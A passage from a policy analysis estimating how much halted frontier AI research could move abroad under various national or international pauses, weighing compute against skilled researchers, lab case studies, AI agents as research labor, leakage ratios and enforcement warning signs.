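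Suppose a lab starts with an output of 1 and gives both inputs equal weight. The table shows what happens if it hires ten times as many researchers without buying chips, and what happens if it keeps its researchers but loses nine-tenths of its chips:

| σ | Ten times the researchers, same chips | Same researchers, a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 0.18 |
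| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 0.55 |

When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and the first result is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or 1.8. Even an unlimited number of researchers would raise this lab's output only to 2. If σ is 2.58, a relocated team with a tenth of its old chips could still do almost half its old work.

A lab that kept its chips but lost nine-tenths of its researchers would have the same output as in the last column, because the two inputs have equal weight. Chips and researchers could therefore be complements without chips being the limiting input. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits the work, and for a relocated team that is compute only if the right people have moved.

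Compute probably deserves more weight than skilled staff. A lab that spends sensibly puts its money where it adds most, so the split of its spending roughly indicates the weights. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, is 1, losing nine-tenths of the chips leaves 22 percent of the output, while losing nine-tenths of the staff leaves 46 percent.

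### Estimates from the labs' own choices

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from what labs bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab should buy much more compute per employee if it can easily substitute one for the other, but hardly any more if it needs them in fixed proportions. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including headcounts, wages and the rental price of chips. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

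They then replaced raw FLOP as the research input with the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run that a lab could perform, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that research needs compute and staff in fixed proportions.

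Both results come from the same data. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become a hundred times larger, one experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much. Over the period in the data, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they needed FLOP, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as people do when one input can substitute for another, in this case compute for researchers. If they needed frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because researchers could not replace it.

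Neither number is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that OpenAI's research in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would change the estimates only if the true ratio shifted over the decade. The assumption also means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. This helps explain why that equation fits so well.

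The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1 and so on the side of complements. With data only from 2020 onward, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be above or below 1.

Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive in the 2026 paper they wrote with Cunningham and Althoff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. But the answers might not help much, because few managers could tell the possible outcomes apart. In the equal-weight example, doubling the researchers raises output to 1.33 times its original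 level if σ is 0.5 and to 1.47 times if σ is 2.58. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the two values of σ better, since the answers should be 1.8 and 4.6.

### What past innovations needed

Another way to test the claim is to check how many chips the inventors of successful methods used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett read the original paper for each improvement and, where it gave enough detail, added up the FLOP used in the experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

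Many of the 36 innovations took very little computing. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40 percent utilization could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 used almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and didn't need a full training run to test. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's data over many chips to save memory, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

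Barnett then estimated that about half of these innovations would still have been possible if every research team had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019. This suggests that a relocated team with even a few thousand chips could keep developing new methods.

However, the FLOP needed for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which those chips could perform in a month. A team with 35,000 H100s could run 35 such projects at once and could tolerate most of them failing.

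Barnett counted only the compute reported for experiments in successful papers, so the total leaves out failed attempts and often the larger tests that showed whether a method still worked in a big model. It also leaves out the closed labs, where a pause would halt most of the work, and everything after pretraining. Barnett also points out a bias in the other direction: researchers run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner when chips are scarce, so they used more compute in the past than they strictly needed.

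These omissions largely explain why Barnett's results differ so much from the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu. Barnett measured what it takes to find a method, while Whitfill and Wu's frontier experiments are closer to what it takes to prove that the method works at full size. Some methods show their value only at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over three years, that is about a threefold gain for small models and a sixteenfold gain for the largest, so a lab that tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement.

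This is acceptable for a team that wants to match today's models, because other labs have already tested the methods at full size. But a team that wants to lead has to run the large tests itself, so for that team the estimate near zero is probably more accurate than 2.58.

### Companies rich in one and short of the other

DeepSeek is the usual example of skill replacing chips. According to its technical report, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 of the H800 chips that Nvidia made for China, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used nearly twelve times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the largest Llama 3 model, which DeepSeek-V3 equaled or beat on most tests five months later. General efficiency gains of sixfold a year would account for about a twofold saving in that time. The rest came from the skill of DeepSeek's engineers and Meta's cautious choice of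 a simpler design.

DeepSeek borrowed much of the skill behind V3. By Barnett's count, it invented 5 of the 17 innovations it used in the model, and that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. A relocated team could borrow in the same way. DeepSeek also had more chips than the figure of 2,048 suggests. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions for China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek may also be a misleading example because it was chosen after it succeeded, and many other Chinese companies with good engineers and similar chips achieved less.

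The French company Mistral is more like a relocated project. Three researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023, raised €105 million, and within about five months released a small model that outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size. They were already working in Paris, so no one had to emigrate. Their case shows how quickly a few experienced people can restart on rented machines if they aim below the frontier. Mistral has since raised billions of euros but has never led the field. That fits the claim that computing capacity is the limit, though Mistral also had to compete for staff with richer American companies.

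The opposite case is Abu Dhabi, where the state's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on up to 4,096 rented A100s. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for a far better model fifteen months later. Falcon ranked among the best open models for a few months. Then Mistral released one that did about as well while using 13 billion parameters for each word instead of 180 billion. So a rich government with little experience got a respectable model from rented chips, but it was well behind GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 had used about five times as much compute.

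Meta is the best evidence that owning chips is not enough. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI's rented fleet. Yet Meta spent the summer of 2025 trying to hire other companies' researchers with enormous pay packages. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta disputed. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year. A company that pays anything close to that for one person must believe that skilled people are scarcer for it than chips.

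But Meta's lab for frontier models had perhaps half of those chips, so it probably had less compute than OpenAI. Zuckerberg also promised recruits "industry-leading levels of compute". Top researchers evidently ask about chips before they move, so a host that cannot offer any may fail to attract the people it needs.

The four companies differed in money, management and timing as well as in staff and chips, so σ cannot be estimated from any of these cases. The cases are consistent with the estimates in that skilled people with thousands of chips, or at most tens of thousands, have come close to the frontier several times, but none of these companies has taken the lead with so few chips.

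### AI agents as research labor

This evidence dates mostly from years when people did the research. AI agents now do part of it, writing code, starting experiments and checking the results with little supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

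The AI agents that researchers use need chips to run. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. At the late November market price of $2.90 per H100e-hour, that much would rent 34 H100e around the clock. Three hundred researchers working this way would use about 10,000 H100e. A project that aims to match today's models needs 35,000 to 83,000 H100e in total, so its agents could use between an eighth and three-tenths of its chips.

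That number is rough, with errors in both directions. List prices include profit, so the true number of chips is lower. But a few heavy users pull the average above the median. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day.

A relocated team could instead buy access to AI agents from an American company, if the pause still allowed it to serve customers. The agents would then run on chips in the paused country, and the government could order the company to close the team's account. The team could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would leave fewer chips for experiments.

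Compute has thus become a source of research labor as well as an input to experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the effective workforce is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. A host short of researchers can now use its chips to make up for some of them, but a team short of chips still cannot make more. This is the strongest new reason to think that compute is the deciding factor in whether halted work can move abroad.

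OpenAI's experience suggests the same thing. Its earlier report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The report also describes a small natural experiment. In August OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and within a week the chips assigned to Astra-class training and experiments in the jobs it analyzed fell by 59 percent. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. A lab with more chips than ideas would have left many of them idle, but idle chips are expensive, so some of the replacement work may have been worth little.

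Evidence from Anthropic shows that labor still matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

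If chips and labor had to be used in fixed proportions, and chips were the scarcer input, extra AI labor would not have sped up anything. So METR's result is evidence against a σ of zero, at least for a lab as large as Anthropic. It is less informative about a relocated team, because Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year and may have grown faster than its staff. With a fixed number of chips, a team's agents would start waiting for experiments much sooner.

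Cunningham and colleagues calculate that agents could produce faster and faster progress on a fixed fleet of chips only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the recent increase at about 9 percent, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speedup, which they think are too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that current gains fall short, but it predicts that newer systems will come close and describes the evidence as mixed on whether compute would then be the obstacle. For now, a relocated project would still need more chips to speed up.

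### The case for talent

One reason to doubt that computing capacity is the deciding limit is that skilled staff have knowledge that is never published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company would have had little reason to do this if competitors needed only more chips. Much of this knowledge is about which approaches failed, so experienced staff could avoid repeating some experiments. In the high estimate for matching today's models, a final run takes the equivalent of 8,000 H100s for a year and experiments take another 75,000. Staff who could skip half of those experiments would cut the total from 83,000 to about 45,000, a reduction larger than the number of extra chips most hosts could find.

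How much work each chip does also depends on the skill of the staff. If xAI really ran Colossus 1 at 11 percent utilization, a team that could reach 40 percent would have gained as much as by having 3.6 times as many chips. A new, more efficient training method has the same effect as adding chips and is easier to take abroad.

The third argument concerns the few people who can run a very large training job. Only a handful of companies have done one at the frontier, each at most a few times a year, so few people have led one. OpenAI describes research as a chain in which a failure at any step can hold up everything else. Suppose a project has ten steps. A team that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete the whole chain 35 percent of the time. A less experienced team that gets each step right 70 percent of the time would complete it only 3 percent of the time. The second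 team would need about twelve times as many attempts, and at the frontier each attempt can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated AI research, treats research tasks as complements for a similar reason. If agents do most tasks cheaply, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. At OpenAI, those tasks still include setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that researchers there complain about the agents' judgment and credit people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But the researchers also say agents helped produce key insights for its successor.

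These arguments mean the claim needs qualifying. Without a core of experienced people, a relocated project may produce another model like Falcon, however many chips it has. But the core can be small, as Mistral's founders showed, and the claim already assumes that such people are free to move. Once they have arrived, another hundred researchers would probably add less than another 30,000 chips, especially if AI agents can do much of those researchers' work. The exception is a project meant only to match today's models. It needs so little of the compute available abroad that the people who join it could matter more than extra chips beyond the minimum.

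Chips may come to matter even more relative to skilled staff, because AI agents are already learning some of the rare skills. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models. A government that relies on a few dozen experts staying in the country to keep halted work from moving abroad should check each year whether those experts are still irreplaceable.

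## Four possible pauses worked through with numbers

To calculate leakage, an assessor has to choose how to measure the halted work. Research compute is the most practical measure, because rental contracts, electricity use and company accounts all leave traces of it:

leakage ratio = research compute gained abroad ÷ research compute halted

Neither number includes chips that serve customers.

Suppose a developer with 1.7 million H100e stops work, and some of its former staff secure 50,000 H100e in another country. The new team has about 3 percent of the developer's old capacity. The leakage ratio is higher because part of that old capacity served customers. If half was used for research, as at OpenAI in 2025, the pause halted 850,000 H100e of research capacity, and the ratio is about 6 percent.

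The research share is uncertain. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use 64 percent in an example, which would bring the ratio just below 5 percent. They propose that companies log every computing job, separate research on more capable models from other work, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. An assessor could then look up the research share.

The team's 50,000 H100e could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days at 40 percent utilization, or in about four months at 20 percent. So the team could train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models within a few months, if it already knew exactly what to train.

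Finding out what to train next would take much longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace at which training methods improve is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With 6 percent of the research compute and a tenth of the staff, the team would progress at about 8 percent of the developer's pace, taking nearly 13 years to do what the developer did in one. Even if all the staff came, the pace would be only 28 percent. The exponents are rough, but giving compute a weight of two-thirds, as the labs' spending on salaries suggests, lowers the 8 percent only to 7. A shortage of chips therefore limits the pace of research far more than it prevents any single run.

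Tadepalli also gives a reason to measure leakage in research compute. A company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that if that extra compute is counted separately, AI assistance accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speedup, rather than METR's 80 percent.

### Assumptions and results

The four pauses share these assumptions:

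1. Stocks are those of the end of 2025: 14.4 million H100e in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere. The world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so today's stocks are much larger. The ratios change little if the halted fleets and the foreign ones grow at similar rates.
2. Each pause stops research on more capable models, whatever the size of the run. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would have allowed most of this year's Claude models, so little work would need to move. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP, IT之家 reports.
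3. The leading American developers had about 6.5 million H100e and used half for research, so a US pause halts 3.2 million. The total adds Epoch AI's rough figures for OpenAI (1.7 million), Anthropic (at least 1 million) and xAI (0.6 to 0.7 million) to about 2 million for Google DeepMind and 1.1 million for Meta's frontier lab.
4. Work has restarted when a team runs its first experiments. A lease takes one or two months to sign, installation takes between two weeks and three months, and the team needs one to three months to get its software working.

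The amounts gained abroad, the amounts halted outside the United States, and the months to restart are the author's own ranges, not published estimates.

| Pause | H100e left outside | Research H100e halted | Research H100e gained abroad | Leakage ratio | Months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | At least 19 million | 50,000 | 30,000–50,000 | 60–100% | 1–3 |
| US alone | 5.6 million | 3.2 million | 35,000–366,000 | 1–11% | 3–8 |
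| US, allies and chip-making countries | 3.2–4.4 million | 3.3 million | 10,000–180,000 | 0.3–5% | 6–18 |
| US and China | 3.6 million | 3.7 million | 10,000–200,000 | 0.3–5% | 4–12 |

### The EU, Britain or one US state alone

The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to a chart in the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), which cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. That is under 1 million H100e. If an EU pause halted research using 50,000 H100e, the developers could replace all of that compute with a third of 1 percent of the American stock.

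The most likely route is remote access. A company in Paris could keep its office and staff and rent machines in Texas, perhaps from a cloud provider it already uses. The EU could forbid this by applying the pause to its companies and residents wherever their computing jobs run, but a company could then move its staff to America as well. Barring models trained in breach of the pause from the European market would be stronger, because it would also affect a company that had left. The low end of the range, 60 percent, assumes that research on publicly funded European machines stops and that some teams give up.

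A British pause would apply to a much larger developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But almost all of Google's AI data centers are in the United States, so a ban on large runs in British data centers would barely affect DeepMind's work. If Parliament instead banned people in Britain from doing the research, Google could have employees in California run the same computing jobs within weeks.

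A California law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, but many of the largest machines they use are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. The companies might then move researchers to Seattle or New York, which would require no export license, visa or foreign bank. Congress could prevent this by adopting the same rule for the whole country. Until it did, most of the halted work would probably continue in other states.

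### The United States alone

A US pause leaves 5.6 million H100e outside the United States, but a relocated team could not use most of them. China's 2 million are already in short supply, and Congress can order the American hyperscalers not to rent out their foreign machines. The team's most likely option is to lease from an independent cloud company in Southeast Asia or from G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

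The low estimate assumes that one team gets 35,000 H100e, the least it would need to match today's models in a year. The high estimate assumes three teams. One has 200,000 H100e and keeps improving on those models, while the other two have 83,000 each and only match them. A team that restarts after three to eight months and then needs a year would have its first competitive model 15 to 20 months after the pause begins.

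The pause may free up few foreign machines, because developers can switch their research chips to serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that slows down, research falls to 20 percent of compute and serving customers rises to 51 percent.

The president has most of the power to close the foreign route, through export controls on new chips and emergency powers over money. If the host country were an ally, the government would not have to punish the whole country. Redwood Research suggests prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company particular American services, such as cloud computing. A small team with a state sponsor might still keep going on rented machines, and specialists could join foreign labs.

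### The United States with its allies and the chip-making countries

Suppose the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan join the pause and hold between a third and two-thirds of the 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China. That leaves 1.2 to 2.4 million in other countries, plus China's 2 million. The total outside the pause is not much smaller than in a US pause, but its owners have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips.

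A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to expand would therefore be very reluctant to take the team. The most likely host is a government willing to give up future deliveries, and negotiating with one could easily take a year. The high estimate of 180,000 H100e assumes that the UAE fills the first two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi and gives all their capacity to the project. The low estimate assumes scattered experiments on 10,000 H100e, with no project large enough to match today's models within a year.

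This coalition could also limit how many chips the world makes. Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas among the tools for a pause, along with a chip registry and customer checks. They compare checks before a sale to withholding payroll taxes, and penalties after it to collecting unpaid tax. The early checks matter much more than the later penalties against a one-year project.

The coalition may need members that do not consider themselves important to AI. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in the supply chain. The documents tended to mention finished products, such as language models, and omit materials, packaging services and networking hardware. A government might therefore control something a relocated project needs without having a policy on it.

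China is the main gap. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so the coalition could pressure Beijing. But according to Epoch AI's ownership data, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. China could therefore keep getting some new chips, and specialists who joined its labs would still bring their knowledge with them.

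### The United States with China

If only the United States and China pause, 3.6 million H100e remain outside the pause. The halted capacity rises to 3.7 million H100e if a quarter of China's stock was doing frontier research. Teams from both countries might now want to leave, and they would find more machines to rent. If Beijing also applied the pause to Chinese companies' work abroad, they would have to stop their research on the roughly 750,000 H100e they rent in Southeast Asia.

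The most likely route is to lease computing capacity in the Gulf or Europe. Washington could threaten to cut off new chips, and Beijing could forbid its cloud companies to rent out the capacity they own abroad. Few governments would want to defy both, so the high estimate is only one project of 200,000 H100e. But a European country that had stayed out of the pause might see an unusual chance to lead in AI, and dissuading it would take time.

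The ratio is about the same as for a pause with allies, but the two pauses would have very different results. If China is outside the pause, its labs keep working with 2 million H100e, which the ratio does not include.

Secret work inside the two countries would breach the pause but would not count as relocation, and falling training costs make it harder to find. One reply to backslashN concludes that a pause under Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make new training methods public, could not last as long as its designers hoped.

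### How the results change

The table changes one assumption at a time in the case where the United States pauses alone. The new ratios are also the author's own. They show only the high end, because the low end of 1 percent could still apply in each case.

| Change | Highest leakage ratio | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | First competitive model after 15–20 months |
| Compute needs fall sixfold a year | 11% | Matching 2026 models takes 1,000–2,300 H100e after two years |
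| Someone carries out the weights of a leading model | 11% | Today's capabilities are available abroad within days |
| One more gigawatt opens abroad | 17–40% | Little effect before 2028 |
| Developers get six months' notice | 27% | Work restarts within weeks |
| The US government refuses to enforce its controls | 43% | Buildings and power become the limit |

The ratio measures chips rather than results, so it doesn't account for falling compute needs. If those needs fell sixfold a year, the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, then after two years a team with less than a tenth of 1 percent of the halted research compute could match the models of 2026. If needs only halved each year, matching them would take 9,000 to 21,000 H100e.

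A very small team might not get the full benefit, because many new methods help most in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one method saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. This is only a mild objection here, because a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would still need about 3 × 10²⁴ after two sixfold reductions, which is large enough for most such methods to work. The objection is stronger for the team's small experiments.

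Stolen or exported weights also leave the ratio unchanged, because nobody gains chips. Skipping one final run saves the equivalent of 8,000 H100s for a year, which lowers what a matching program needs from 35,000–83,000 H100 equivalents to 27,000–75,000.

Another gigawatt would add about 900,000 H100e. If the relocated projects received a fifth of that, the share G42 would have received under the 2025 draft agreement, the highest ratio would rise to 17 percent. It would reach 40 percent only if they received all of it. A host that had not yet begun building would probably need at least two years to add the gigawatt.

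Notice of a pause could make a larger difference than a new site, and sooner. Suppose each of five developers uses the six months' notice to put 100,000 H100e under the control of a foreign affiliate that the pause does not bind. At late November prices, each lease would cost about $2.5 billion a year, roughly 25% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. Finding the machines would be harder than paying for them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the supply of compute. A legislature could prevent most of these transfers by freezing new foreign leases from the day it announces the bill.

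The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). If a president who disliked the pause refused to enforce it and let relocated projects buy that many H200s, the ratio could reach 43 percent. But the projects would need more than a gigawatt of finished data centers to use the chips, so the ratio would stay much lower in the first year or two.

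### Common errors

Counting announced gigawatts greatly overstates what a host can offer. The announced capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus alone would nearly double the compute outside a US pause, but no chips have been reported running there yet.

Confusing location with control can produce errors in either direction. MUFG writes that the United States "controls" about 75 percent of frontier AI compute, but the chart shows computing power by country. Oracle's machines in Batam are outside the United States, but Congress can still tell Oracle what to do with them. Liu and Turobov find that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while activity on its territory accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its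 activity proves that a government has control.

With 50,000 H100e, a team that makes no serious mistakes can produce one model at today's level in 58 days. The same team would do research at about 8 percent of its former employer's pace, which people often overlook when they cite the 58-day run to show that a pause is useless.

Counting rivals' own progress as relocation inflates the result most. If an assessor treated all of China's 2 million H100e as relocated work, the leakage ratio for a US pause would be 63 percent instead of 1 to 11 percent. A government that believed the higher number might focus on stopping researchers at airports, which would not affect labs that were already in China before the pause.

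### Signs to watch

A long lease by an unlikely tenant is probably the best early sign. Matching today's models requires at least 14,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, close together, for about a year. Large companies regularly sign leases of this size, but a company that is a few months old and has no customers deserves a closer look if it pays in advance or has a government guarantee. So does a large site whose operator doesn't name the user, though many ordinary tenants also prefer privacy.

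Leases that developers sign before a pause are easier to investigate, because the developers are still under the government's authority. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the evaluators could ask about foreign contracts. Published compute accounts would help less. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the ways to cheat their system, and they think even careful audits would have an error of about 6 percent. For a developer with 1.7 million H100e, that is about 100,000 H100e, twice what the team in the first example had.

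A change of headquarters or ultimate parent matters most when model rights, research contracts or senior staff move with it. A company that sets up a new holding company in London may be doing so only for tax reasons. If it also transfers its leases in Malaysia to the new parent, it may be preparing to work outside the pause.

Chip imports can confirm a suspicion but rarely give early warning. An assessor should look for a jump in server imports without a known customer, and for shipments that appear in only one country's records. Juniewicz did not publish the $3 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 until September 2026. At $50,000 a chip, the 14,000 B300s for a relocated project would cost about $700 million, so they would be harder to spot in trade records, and the project could finish before anyone noticed.
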